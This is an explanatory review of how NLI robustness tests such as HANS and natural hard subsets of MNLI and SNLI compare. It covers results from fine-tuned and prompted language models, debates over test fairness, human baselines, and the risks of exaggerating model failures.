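Researchers often use these tests to choose between training methods, and for that purpose the size of the gap matters less than whether the tests rank the methods in the same order. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022) provides a direct comparison. In self-rationalization, a model learns to write a short explanation along with its answer. For instance, it might label a pair of sentences "contradiction" and add that a family can't play in the tide and sit down to dinner at the same time.

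Six versions of BART, T5 and GPT-2, with 140 to 774 million parameters, were trained on between 1,000 and 100,000 SNLI pairs, with and without explanations. All of them were then evaluated on two constructed tests, HANS and CAD. CAD consists of existing examples that people edited to change the label.

They also used two hard subsets of the SNLI test set. The first contains the pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. To build the second, they found 3,496 features that predict a label in the training data, such as the word "sleeping", which predicts contradiction. They then kept the few hundred test pairs in which such features point only to wrong labels. Overlap of at least 0.8 was the strongest feature, but it was one of thousands, so the second subset tests reliance on many clues at once.

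With little training data, the two kinds of test mostly agreed. Explanations made the BART and GPT-2 models more robust on both. With more data, explanations lowered accuracy on the hard subsets for all of these models except BART-large, but Ross and colleagues report a similar loss on HANS only for BART-base. The tests disagreed more clearly about T5-large. Explanations lowered its accuracy on HANS at every training size, but with 5,000 or more examples they narrowed the gap between easy and hard SNLI pairs. A researcher could have reached opposite conclusions about the method depending on which test they used.

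Ross and colleagues also trained four models on 1,000 pairs with shuffled explanations, so that each pair came with another pair's explanation. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with training without explanations. The hard subset is the one based on the 3,496 features.

| Model | Explanations | HANS | CAD | Hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | Matching | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.4 |
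| BART-base | Shuffled | −0.2 | −5.6 | −4.4 |
| GPT-2 medium | Matching | +1.4 | +0.8 | +3.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | Shuffled | +1.0 | −2.5 | 0.0 |
| BART-large | Matching | +0.4 | +1.8 | +2.0 |
| BART-large | Shuffled | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 |
| T5-large | Matching | −1.1 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| T5-large | Shuffled | +3.0 | −0.2 | −2.6 |

All four models do better with matching explanations than with shuffled ones on the hard subset, but BART-large and T5-large do better with shuffled ones on HANS. This is surprising because a shuffled explanation gives no useful information about its pair. The reversal is uncertain for both models, because the difference could be chance on HANS for BART-large and on the hard subset for T5-large. The models also scored only 50–53% on HANS before explanations were added, and the test may not compare methods reliably when every model is near chance.

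Ross and colleagues measured how closely the effect of explanations on one test correlated with the effect on another across all the training conditions. The correlation was 0.45 between HANS and the hypothesis-only hard subset, and 0.27 between HANS and CAD, which people made by editing real examples. With six models and six training sizes, there were at most 36 comparisons, too few to show that the two correlations differ. But there is no sign that the constructed tests agree with each other better than they agree with natural data. For all four models, matching and shuffled explanations ranked in the same order on CAD as on the hard subset.

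## Does the gap appear in models that were not fine-tuned on the task?

A large language model can attempt NLI without training on labelled pairs. The researcher writes a prompt that explains the labels and gives a premise and a hypothesis, and the model answers. The prompt can include no worked examples (zero-shot) or a handful (few-shot).

Prompted models are useful for testing the rarity explanation because passives and words like "probably" may be rare in MNLI but are common in the books and web pages that large models train on. But a prompted model also may not have learned from MNLI that overlap goes with entailment, so a high score on HANS would fit either explanation, rare grammar or the overlap heuristic.

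A more informative test is to then give the same model a few dozen MNLI examples and see whether its accuracy on non-entailed pairs collapses. So few examples are very unlikely to damage its ability to interpret passives, so if accuracy does collapse, they must have changed how the model answers rather than its grammatical ability.

### BERT before and after a few examples

Rajaee and colleagues tried this with BERT, which is pre-trained to fill in blanks. They put a blank between the premise and the hypothesis and compared the probabilities of "yes" (entailment), "maybe" (neutral) and "no" (contradiction). They then fine-tuned BERT on small samples in the same format. In a second version, they balanced the samples by drawing equally from four levels of overlap for each label. The table gives accuracies in percent, with entailed pairs before the slash and non-entailed pairs after it.

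| Sample size | MNLI, ordinary sample | HANS, ordinary sample | HANS, balanced sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | 57.5 / 53.1 | – |
| 16 | 45.6 | 73.2 / 34.4 | 95.6 / 9.3 |
| 32 | 46.9 | 98.3 / 3.3 | 82.2 / 21.5 |
| 64 | 49.6 | 99.4 / 1.1 | 69.8 / 35.1 |
| 128 | 52.7 | 99.9 / 0.1 | 95.7 / 7.7 |
| 512 | 61.4 | 100 / 0.1 | 86.8 / 15.8 |

(For the balanced samples, the size is the number of examples per label.)

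Without task training, BERT had little preference for either answer. After 32 examples, it answered "entailment" to nearly every HANS pair, although its MNLI accuracy was only 46.9% (guessing gives 33%). The preference for "entailment" therefore appeared long before BERT could do the task, and Rajaee and colleagues conclude that it comes from fine-tuning, not pre-training.

BERT averaged 55.3% on HANS before fine-tuning, barely better than chance, so any accuracy it lost during fine-tuning doesn't show that it had known the grammar.

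Balanced samples helped somewhat, but results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of up to 21.5 points on the non-entailed pairs. Overall accuracy on HANS stayed between 51% and 53% at every sample size. Balancing made BERT answer "entailment" less often, but it didn't make BERT better at distinguishing entailed from non-entailed pairs.

### Large language models on HANS

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report the most detailed results for prompted models. They took 3,000 pairs from each part of HANS, with equal numbers from each label and template, and 3,000 pairs from the MNLI development data. The table gives zero-shot accuracies in percent, again with entailed pairs before the slash.

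| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7 / 100.0 | 95.8 / 73.5 | 96.7 / 80.0 | 85.6 |
| Gemini-Pro | 81.3 / 97.7 | 88.6 / 48.6 | 77.9 / 47.2 | 76.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 69.5 / 83.8 | 58.6 / 58.3 | 67.5 / 40.2 | 56.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.3 / 96.8 | 99.7 / 39.9 | 83.9 / 11.1 | 74.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 84.3 / 89.2 | 88.3 / 48.3 | 79.0 / 40.1 | 62.2 |
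| Llama 2 13B | 99.0 / 42.2 | 99.7 / 6.0 | 95.9 / 0.8 | 54.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.9 / 96.2 | 57.9 / 73.9 | 48.8 / 75.9 | 49.4 |

GPT-4 labelled every non-entailed lexical overlap pair correctly. A fifth of those pairs are passives, which fine-tuned BERT almost always gets wrong. Gemini-Pro scored 97.7% on the same pairs, so even if all its mistakes were on passives, it labelled at least 88% of the passives correctly. These results fit the idea that BERT lacked some knowledge of passives that larger models have acquired.

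The other two parts of HANS are much harder for most of these models. Llama 3 70B got only 11.1% of the non-entailed constituent pairs right, although these pairs depend on ordinary words such as "or", "unless" and "probably". It's unlikely that a model of this size was trained on too few sentences containing "or".

The models also differ in which label they favour. Averaged over the three parts, Llama 2 13B scored 98.2% on entailed pairs and 16.3% on non-entailed ones, but Mistral 7B scored 53.5% and 82.0%. Yuan and colleagues write that the models consistently favour entailment on these tests, which isn't true of Mistral 7B.

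These models may have seen the task in training. Most of them were further trained to follow instructions, and that training may have included NLI data. Yuan and colleagues suggest overfitting to NLI or similar tasks as one possible reason for the models' preferred labels.

### Adding examples to the prompt

Yuan and colleagues also put three randomly chosen MNLI examples into the prompt. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the model can't lose any knowledge of grammar. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, they then tried prompts with examples from the part of HANS being tested.

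| Examples in the prompt | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 / 83.8 | 58.6 / 58.3 | 67.5 / 40.2 |
| From MNLI | 93.3 / 38.7 | 91.3 / 23.3 | 96.7 / 9.3 |
| From HANS | 86.3 / 90.3 | 81.7 / 56.3 | 82.3 / 35.0 |

Adding MNLI examples to the prompt lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs from 83.8% to 38.7%. The model had labelled most of these pairs correctly without the examples, so unfamiliar grammar can't explain the new errors. This is the clearest evidence from a prompted model that a low HANS score can come from how a model answers.

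Three examples are too few to teach a link between overlap and entailment, so they probably triggered a tendency the model already had. The examples' labels may also matter. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a 530-billion-parameter model gave a label much more often when more of the examples in its prompt had that label.

That model scored 70.2% on HANS with two examples. Its accuracy rose to 73% when both examples were entailed pairs, and to 78.6% with more examples and a different cut-off between the two labels. Some of its errors therefore came from the position of the cut-off.

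The effect of MNLI examples varies between models. Llama 2 70B's accuracy on the non-entailed pairs fell below 4% in all three parts of HANS, while GPT-4's stayed at 99.3% on lexical overlap and rose from 80% to 92% on the constituent part. Llama 2 7B also improved on the non-entailed pairs in every part.

Adding examples from HANS to the prompt raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 63% to 72%, averaged over both labels and all three parts of HANS. Yuan and colleagues say that even these examples made the model perform worse than it did with none, but that is true only for the non-entailed pairs in two of the parts.

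Examples can also show a model what kind of answer to give. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3.1 and Mistral models without instruction training did badly on HANS zero-shot but much better with a single example. A low zero-shot score may therefore mean only that the prompt didn't make the answer format clear to the model.

### Asking the model to reason first

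In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Yuan and colleagues found that this generally helped. One gain they highlight is in Llama 2 13B's accuracy on the non-entailed constituent pairs, which rose from 0.8% to 41.7%. But its accuracy on the entailed pairs fell by 42 points, so the prompting had only shifted its answers toward non-entailment.

GPT-4's improvement on the same part was real, since its accuracy rose from 80% to 94% on the non-entailed pairs and stayed at about 96% on the entailed ones. But its accuracy on the non-entailed subsequence pairs fell from 73.5% to 61.3%.

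*In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT, PaLM and Llama 2 models on HANS and two sentence-rewriting tasks, using prompts with labelled examples. Chain-of-thought prompts improved accuracy on test items similar to the examples in the prompt, but often lowered it on items where a superficial rule gives the wrong answer. Models trained on more code tended to do better on those items, and model size mattered less.

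### Fine-tuning large models on MNLI

If training on MNLI creates the preference for "entailment", large models trained on it should show that preference too. In September 2026, Gao and colleagues reported a test of this in which they fine-tuned two models on only 1,000 MNLI examples and tested them on all of HANS. Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.9% on entailed pairs and 39.2% on non-entailed ones, and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 99.2% and 45.1%. Both models scored above 90% on MNLI with the labels merged into two.

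They also added an instruction to every training example, warning the model not to predict entailment just because the hypothesis's words appear in the premise, and left it out at test time. The warning made little difference. Llama scored 98.9% on the entailed pairs and 42.3% on the non-entailed pairs, and Qwen scored 99.5% and 43.4%. A method that also trained the models against a deliberately bad instruction did slightly better on the non-entailed pairs, with 47.5% for Llama and 50.3% for Qwen.

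The fine-tuned Llama's scores resemble those of RoBERTa-large, although Llama is a much larger model. They differ from the zero-shot scores of its close relative Llama 3 8B, which averaged 83.9% on entailed pairs and 59.2% on non-entailed ones in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues. Averaged over both labels, the two Llama models are nearly equal, at 69.6% with fine-tuning and 71.5% without. The comparison is rough because the models and samples differ, but it suggests that fine-tuning on MNLI mainly makes a model more likely to answer "entailment" and does little to help it distinguish entailed pairs from non-entailed ones.

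In paraphrase detection, three prompted models showed a smaller gap than fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, which fell by about 50 points from QQP to PAWS. With zero-shot prompts in tests by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-4 fell from 73.7% to 64.2% and GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 81.2% to 74.3%. Gemini-Pro fell further, from 75.9% to 47.4%.

### The newest scores and the missing comparison

The most recent HANS score for a prompted model appears to come from Min and colleagues' June 2025 paper, which also includes their experiment with meaning graphs and BERT. GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS, both zero-shot and with five examples, compared with 91% on MNLI zero-shot. They don't break down the HANS score by label.

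Their other results suggest, however, that a good share of GPT-4o's original 5,400 or so errors on HANS were wrong "yes" answers. Adding the meaning graphs to the prompt raised its accuracy to 87% and produced 1,759 more "no" answers among the 30,000 pairs. Together, these figures imply that GPT-4o corrected its answers on roughly 1,600 non-entailed pairs and switched from right to wrong on roughly 100 entailed ones. The graphs also lowered its MNLI accuracy to 75%, so they didn't improve its performance generally.

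Nobody seems to have published HANS scores for the leading models of 2026. The nearest recent work, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026), tested eight language models on other NLI data in November 2026, including Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. All eight scored between 93% and 98% on 148 newly written pairs without the best-known clues in the hypothesis. The models can clearly draw ordinary inferences, but these pairs weren't chosen for high overlap.

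There also seems to be no study that scores the same prompted model on both HANS and natural high-overlap pairs. Yuan and colleagues compare HANS with an MNLI sample that covers every level of overlap, and report one accuracy for all three labels. It therefore isn't known whether the two tests would give conflicting results for prompted models, as they did for RoBERTa-large in the comparison by Joshi and colleagues.

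To make this comparison, a researcher would only have to prompt a model with the MNLI development set and sort its answers by overlap and label.

The clues in natural pairs would still complicate the result, because prompted models can use them too. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed all the nouns from their new pairs and measured how much of each model's above-chance accuracy remained. The eight models kept 50–75% on pairs written in the style of MNLI and 37–57% on pairs without the usual clues.

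### Test items in the training data

HANS and MNLI have been public for years, so both may be in a language model's pre-training data. Memorising HANS would inflate the model's score on it. Pre-training on MNLI with its labels would give the model an advantage on the natural subset, and the model could also learn to associate overlap with entailment without any fine-tuning.

Madaan and colleagues trained two Llama-style models and searched the training data for runs of eight tokens from the test items. They found little or nothing from HANS. Large parts of MNLI and SNLI matched, but this didn't raise the models' scores. They suspect that the matches are mostly premises, which came from public texts.

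The search could miss a copy of HANS that uses a different layout. Many HANS premises have fewer than eight words, so a match might have to include words from the hypothesis, which may not directly follow the premise in another layout.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested OLMo among other models, and searched the public training data of an earlier version of it. They found 21% of MNLI's premises there, but very few of its longer hypotheses. Pairs whose premise appeared in that data held up no better than the others when words were removed or shuffled. This is evidence against memorisation as the main reason for high MNLI scores, at least in models whose data researchers can inspect.

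Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-4 was trained on HANS. Its perfect score on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs could be a sign of memorisation, but it scored only 73.5% on the subsequence pairs, and a model that had memorised HANS should have done better. Contamination with HANS also can't explain the other models' low scores.

### How strictly does the prompt define entailment?

A fine-tuned model learns what counts as entailment from thousands of labelled pairs, whereas a prompted model has to rely on the wording of the prompt. Yuan and colleagues asked whether the hypothesis is true given the premise, and Min and colleagues asked whether it "logically follows". Neither prompt specifies whether a hypothesis that is "very probably true" counts as entailed, as it did for the annotators of one early dataset.

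Whether entailment includes very probable inferences matters most for the constituent part of HANS. Someone who accepts such inferences could reasonably say that "Probably the artists saw the authors" entails "The artists saw the authors". If tourists are usually truthful, the same person could say that "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" entails "The lawyer saw the banker". A model could give these answers and still understand "probably" and "said". Probable inference doesn't justify the same answer for a subject-object swap, and most of the prompted models do best on the part of HANS that contains the swaps.

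A loose standard can't account for all the errors, though. Two of the five non-entailed constituent templates produce pairs that fail even a loose standard. "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" doesn't make it likely that the senators ran, nor does "The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author" make it likely that the athletes saw the author. These two templates supply 40% of the non-entailed pairs in that part. Even if all of Llama 3 70B's correct answers on the non-entailed pairs came from these templates, it would still have got at least 72% of their pairs wrong.

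Some errors are also plain misreadings. Given "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers", Gemini-Pro wrongly inferred that the professor had recommended them, and its explanation was that the hypothesis restated the premise.

A model may also score lower on MNLI if it labels pairs more strictly than the annotators did. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, on 400 MNLI pairs. It scored 71.8%, well below the 87.8% that a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base scored on the full development set. But Grok scored 98.2% on new pairs in MNLI's style, which were kept only if the human labels agreed with the intended one. Greater strictness may explain Grok's lower score on MNLI, though Talman and Chatzikyriakidis didn't test this.

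Madaan and colleagues also examined 40 MNLI pairs that Llama 3.1 405B had supposedly got wrong, and found some ambiguity in every one. A model that applies a strict definition of entailment could thus be marked wrong on natural pairs that it interprets correctly, and a model that applies a loose one could be marked wrong on HANS. Nobody seems to have measured this effect yet, which would require giving the same model both definitions and comparing its answers on both tests, template by template for HANS.

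## When does failure on rare language count as a weakness of the model?

Two researchers who agree on every score reported for RoBERTa-large could still disagree about whether 56.2% on the non-entailed HANS pairs is a weakness. One might say that a test is fair only if the model could have learned how to find the right answers from its training data, so if no MNLI examples show why "probably" matters, the fault lies with MNLI. The other might reply that an English speaker understands "Probably the artists saw the authors" without practising on such sentences, so a model that misunderstands it is worse at English, whatever the cause.

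### Could anything have learned it from the data?

McCoy and colleagues set a minimum frequency for the verb patterns in HANS because they thought it "arguably unfair" to test a model on a pattern it had never encountered. Geiger, Cases and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, turned this concern into an exact condition for a fair test.

They treat a problem as a tree of small steps, as in arithmetic, where computing (2 + 3) × 4 means adding first and then multiplying. They then define a very simple learner that knows the tree in advance and sees the correct result of every step in each training example. All it does is memorise a table of inputs and results for each step. A training set is fair if this learner can then solve the whole problem perfectly, which the following condition guarantees:

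for every step a, and every input i that a can receive, some training example gives a the input i.

Their small example uses logical sentences of the form "A ⇒ B", meaning "if A then B", which is false only when A is true (T) and B is false (F). Each sentence has a symbol in front of B, either ¬, which reverses B's value, or ε, which leaves it unchanged. Four of the eight possible sentences are enough for training.

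| Training sentence | Right-hand side | Whole sentence | Test sentence | Right-hand side | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T ⇒ εF | F | False | T ⇒ ¬T | F | False |
| T ⇒ ¬F | T | True | T ⇒ εT | T | True |
| F ⇒ ¬T | F | True | F ⇒ ¬F | T | True |
| F ⇒ εT | T | True | F ⇒ εF | F | True |

The test sentence T ⇒ ¬T does not appear in the training data, but the learner can infer that it is false. The third training sentence gives ¬T as F, and the first gives "if T then F" as false.

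Suppose we delete the first training sentence. The remaining three are all true, so a learner could conclude that every "if" sentence is true, and nothing in its data would contradict this. It would get T ⇒ ¬T wrong, but because of the data rather than a flaw in the learner. MNLI is similar to this reduced training set but isn't quite as bad, since a few hundred of its fully overlapping pairs contradict the overlap heuristic.

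### Failing a fair test

Geiger and colleagues then generated NLI pairs full of negations and quantifiers (words like "every" and "some"). For example, "Every tall kid happily kicks every rock" entails "No tall kid does not kick some large rock." In the hardest version, the 500,000 training pairs came from the smallest selection that met the condition. The labels were equally common. The table gives accuracies in percent, and the last row comes from a later paper.

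| Model | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 88.0 | 54.0 |
| Tree network, one sentence at a time | 67.0 | 53.7 |
| LSTM, a recurrent network | 98.4 | 52.5 |
| LSTM with attention | 73.7 | 47.3 |
| Tree network, both sentences together | 99.7 | 80.2 |
| The same with a more flexible way of combining words | 99.9 | 90.3 |
| BERT | 100.0 | 88.5 |

The first four models are standard designs, and they did worse than a rule that just counts negative words. In these data, an entailed pair always has an even number of negations and negative quantifiers, and a contradictory pair has an odd number, so answering "entailment" for even and "contradiction" for odd would get two thirds of the test right. We can't blame the four models' errors on a lack of data, because the simple learner solves the test perfectly from the same examples.

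Geiger and colleagues blamed the models' architecture. Most of the standard designs compress each sentence separately before comparing the two, while the two successful tree networks combine the sentences phrase by phrase. They wondered whether a general-purpose model might one day do as well, and two years later BERT did. The BERT result in the table comes from *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021). BERT reads both sentences together, but it was also pre-trained, so we can't tell whether the joint reading or the pre-training made the difference.

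The strict condition is hard to apply to HANS because it requires the right answer for every intermediate step, and MNLI gives only one label for each pair. When Geiger and colleagues withheld the intermediate answers, their test became unfair by their own definition, and all six models failed it. By this standard, nobody can show that any test of an MNLI-trained model is fair, including MNLI's own test set.

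A looser version of the idea works with ordinary English. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, took sentences from SNLI and replaced one noun with a more general or more specific one that also occurs in SNLI. "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", but not vice versa. Without "not", only the second sentence entails the first. BERT trained on SNLI scored 94.4% on the pairs without "not" and 2.2% on the pairs with it.

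Their test wasn't designed to study overlap, but the hypothesis about flowers shares six of its seven words with the premise, enough to pass the 0.8 threshold for the natural subset. The overlap heuristic can't explain BERT's score of 2.2%, because half of the pairs are entailments and a model that always answered "entailment" would score 50%. To score so low, BERT must have compared "plants" with "flowers" correctly and ignored the effect of "not". A model can therefore fail almost all of a high-overlap constructed test for a reason unrelated to overlap.

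Geiger and colleagues trace the failure to gaps in the training data, since only 38 SNLI examples have a negation in both sentences. MNLI has about 18,000 such examples, but adding it to the training data changed almost nothing. They suspect that the MNLI examples don't show how "not" reverses an inference. If so, counting how often a word or construction occurs in the training data isn't enough to show that a test is fair.

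They then trained BERT further on some of the negated pairs and tested it on nouns that hadn't appeared with "not" in that training. They describe this as a hard but fair test, because BERT had already learned how the nouns were related and had been trained on how "not" affects other nouns. It scored 90.0%, and its accuracy on SNLI hardly changed.

### How well do people do on HANS?

The other position, that a competent speaker handles these sentences without practice, depends on how well people do on them. On HANS, 95 crowd workers averaged 76%. Each labelled 57 pairs, along with ten very easy control pairs, and McCoy and colleagues discarded another 105 workers for getting a control wrong. Three linguists who hadn't heard of the project averaged 97%.

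This gives the position only limited support. The linguists' results show that the sentences have clear answers, but linguists have a lot of practice with unusual sentences, and the people without that practice got about one pair in four wrong.

HANS may not be as much harder than MNLI for people as the scores of 76% and 92% suggest. The 92% comes from Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, who had five workers label each pair and used the majority label. The 76% is an average over individual workers. If five workers were each right 76% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right with probability

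10 × 0.76³ × 0.24² + 5 × 0.76⁴ × 0.24 + 0.76⁵ ≈ 0.91

In practice, workers probably make mistakes on the same difficult pairs, so voting would help less than this. But much of the difference between 76% and 92% could come from voting. The workers in Nangia and Bowman's study had also practised on 20 examples. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that human scores on language benchmarks are generally unreliable, and describes one test that admitted only workers who had scored at or above the median during training.

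The pattern of people's errors on HANS is more informative than their average. The table compares the crowd workers with the two models that Joshi and colleagues tested. The last column shows how often each would answer "entailment" if the two labels were equally common. All figures are percentages.

| | Entailed pairs correct | Non-entailed pairs correct | Average | Answers of "entailment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
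| Crowd workers | 75 | 77 | 76 | 49 |
| BERT-base | 99.2 | 12.9 | 56 | 93 |
| RoBERTa-large | 99.9 | 56.2 | 78 | 72 |

RoBERTa-large's average accuracy is slightly higher than the crowd workers', but nearly all its mistakes are accepting false hypotheses. The workers made both kinds of mistake, as people should when sentences confuse them or their attention lapses. They rejected a quarter of the entailed hypotheses, which they would not have done if they had followed the overlap heuristic, because it accepts every hypothesis in HANS.

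The way McCoy and colleagues filtered the workers doesn't explain this balance. In five of the controls, the two sentences were identical, and in the other five the hypothesis added "did not". A worker who judged only by shared words could have passed all ten, so the filter wouldn't have removed people who used the heuristic. The averages could still hide opposite biases on different constructions, such as accepting too many hypotheses for sentences with "unless" and rejecting too many for passives.

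People also need far less training on the task. Nangia and Bowman's workers reached 92% on MNLI after 20 practice examples, whereas BERT-large scored about 76% after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples and about 87% with the full training set. People already have most of the knowledge the task requires. A defender of the fairness condition could answer that people acquired this knowledge from many years of hearing and reading English, and that the first three models tested on HANS had no comparable experience. This argument is weaker for BERT and RoBERTa-large, which were pre-trained on a great deal of English.

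A test of whether a model understands English as people do should include rare constructions, because people learn them despite their rarity. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) describes mastery of rare and complex constructions as a crucial part of what people know about language. It reports that even fairly small language models learn the form of constructions such as "let alone", but often seem not to grasp the meaning. *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning* (2025) cites a related weakness in large models, which can interpret a well-established construction even when it contains unusual words, but struggle to tell apart constructions with the same syntax. Native speakers do this easily.

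### What "not robust" can mean

Part of the disagreement arises because "not robust" can mean that the model uses a faulty rule, that it will often fail in ordinary use, or that it can't learn the distinction the test requires. The fairness condition matters most for the third claim, because failing to learn a distinction that was missing from the training data doesn't show that the model can't learn it. The condition matters much less to someone deciding whether to use the trained model, because the model will make the same mistakes whether or not the test was fair.

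A constructed test is the best way to look for a faulty rule, because it can include many pairs that the rule gets wrong. The evidence is strongest when the errors all go in the direction the rule predicts and the sentences are otherwise plain, as in the subject-object swaps. A natural subset can also reveal a faulty rule, but only if it includes enough pairs that the rule gets wrong, and an overlap threshold of 0.8 doesn't ensure that.

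To find out how often a model will fail in ordinary use, we need examples that resemble what its users will give it. We can't learn this from HANS, because half of its pairs are counterexamples by design. The natural subset is closer to ordinary use, although crowd workers wrote MNLI's hypotheses for the dataset.

Both tests examine the model after training, so neither can show that it is unable to learn the distinction. Testing whether the model can learn it requires a training experiment, such as Geiger and colleagues' fair tasks or the addition of swapped sentences to MNLI. The MNLI experiment showed that BERT can learn to tell many of the HANS pairs apart.

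BERT's results on negated nouns show that one of the three claims can be true without the others. BERT almost always followed a faulty rule, but the rule did little harm on SNLI, where BERT scored 90.8%, and BERT could learn the distinction with more training.

### Expected errors

A simple calculation shows how RoBERTa-large could use a faulty rule and yet rarely fail because of it. If a share f of the pairs that users submit are counterexample pairs like those in HANS, and the model gets a share e of them wrong, then among N pairs we should expect

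errors on counterexample pairs = N × f × e

The table applies RoBERTa-large's error rates on the two tests, 43.8% for HANS and 6.4% for the natural subset, to 10,000 submitted pairs.

| Share of counterexample pairs | Errors at the HANS rate | Errors at the natural rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 9 | 1 |
| 2% | 88 | 13 |
| 20% | 876 | 128 |

A share of 0.2% is close to Tu and colleagues' count of fully overlapping counterexamples in MNLI. RoBERTa-large gets about 10% of ordinary MNLI pairs wrong, or roughly 1,000 in 10,000, so nine errors would be less than 1% of the total. Fixing them would make almost no difference to a user. When such counterexamples are this rare, the model could get them wrong as often as it does in HANS and still seldom fail because of overlap.

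But other uses could involve many more counterexamples. Suppose a program uses the model to check whether a shortened or rearranged sentence still follows from the original. Nearly all its pairs would have high overlap, and 20% of them might be counterexamples. At the HANS rate, the model would make 876 errors on the counterexamples, probably more than on all the other pairs combined. In each of these errors, the program would accept a statement that the original doesn't support, which is the mistake it is meant to prevent.

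The HANS rate is an equally weighted average over fifteen templates, so it could be too high or too low for a particular use. For example, someone trying to fool the model would use only the template it handles worst.

### Tests that single out one model

Researchers can also make a hard test by choosing examples that a particular model gets wrong. A low score on such a test partly reflects that choice. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*.

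They filtered four existing datasets, including MNLI and SNLI, with each of 18 models in turn. In each round, they trained many weak classifiers on the filtering model's internal representations, then removed the test examples that most of these classifiers labelled correctly. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI development set, but none scored above 45% on the examples that remained after filtering with the strongest model.

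Filtering a test with a model hurt that model most. Phang and colleagues ranked 18 models before and after filtering. Almost every model fell several places on the test it had helped filter, and none rose. The rankings also changed a great deal depending on which model did the filtering, so a researcher could make a model look better or worse by choosing a different filter.

They found signs of the same effect when people wrote the examples. For ANLI, an NLI test, crowd workers tried to write pairs that a model would get wrong. RoBERTa-large was the target in the second and third rounds, and it scored markedly below chance on them, while most other models scored at about chance.

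Filtering also disproportionately kept pairs on which human annotators disagreed, and stronger filtering models kept more of them. Some of these pairs may have wrong labels or no single right answer, in which case a low score could mean only that the model's answers differed from doubtful labels.

The concern applies much less to HANS, because McCoy and colleagues didn't select pairs based on a model's answers. They started from a hypothesis about a faulty rule and wrote templates on which it would fail. A model is therefore certain to fail on HANS only if it follows that rule, whereas it is certain to do badly on a test built from its own mistakes, whatever caused them. The template also fixes each pair's label, so pairs with doubtful labels don't build up in HANS as they do with filtering.

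McCoy and colleagues knew something about models' weaknesses before they designed their test, since they built on a pilot study in which recurrent networks had failed on one of the constructions. They took several other constructions from research on sentences that people misread. But they didn't tune the test against BERT, and three very different models failed much as BERT did.

### Reporting a failure without exaggerating it

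Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that researchers often make language models sound less capable than they are. He is especially critical of absolute scores on tests built from a model's mistakes, calling these scores "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". If a model makes any errors, someone could collect them into a test on which it scores zero. Someone could build the same kind of test for a careful human annotator, who will sometimes disagree with the majority label.

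He also objects to researchers presenting old results as facts about current models. In a random sample of ten papers analysing pre-trained models at a 2021 conference, none studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. A reader comparing the latest successes with the latest analyses would be comparing different generations of models.

Bowman mainly attributes the problem to a well-meant reaction against hype. A less flattering explanation is that a paper proposing a new method looks better if the existing ones look hopeless. Either motive could lead someone to write that language models can't understand passives when the evidence is BERT's score on one template.

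Exaggerating a failure can also make a real warning less effective. A company whose NLI model gets 90% of its ordinary pairs right has little reason to believe a researcher who says the model doesn't understand English. It may then ignore the narrower and better-supported warning that the model tends to accept rearranged sentences.

Bowman proposes that anyone who describes a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the current best, and whether the test was meant to trick it or a model like it. In the central result here, the model that failed was RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on MNLI for three epochs. It is far behind the leading models of 2026, and McCoy and colleagues designed HANS to defeat a rule they expected models to follow. Bowman asks this only of failures because researchers seldom check whether a new model repeats an old one's failures,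 though they usually check whether it repeats the successes.
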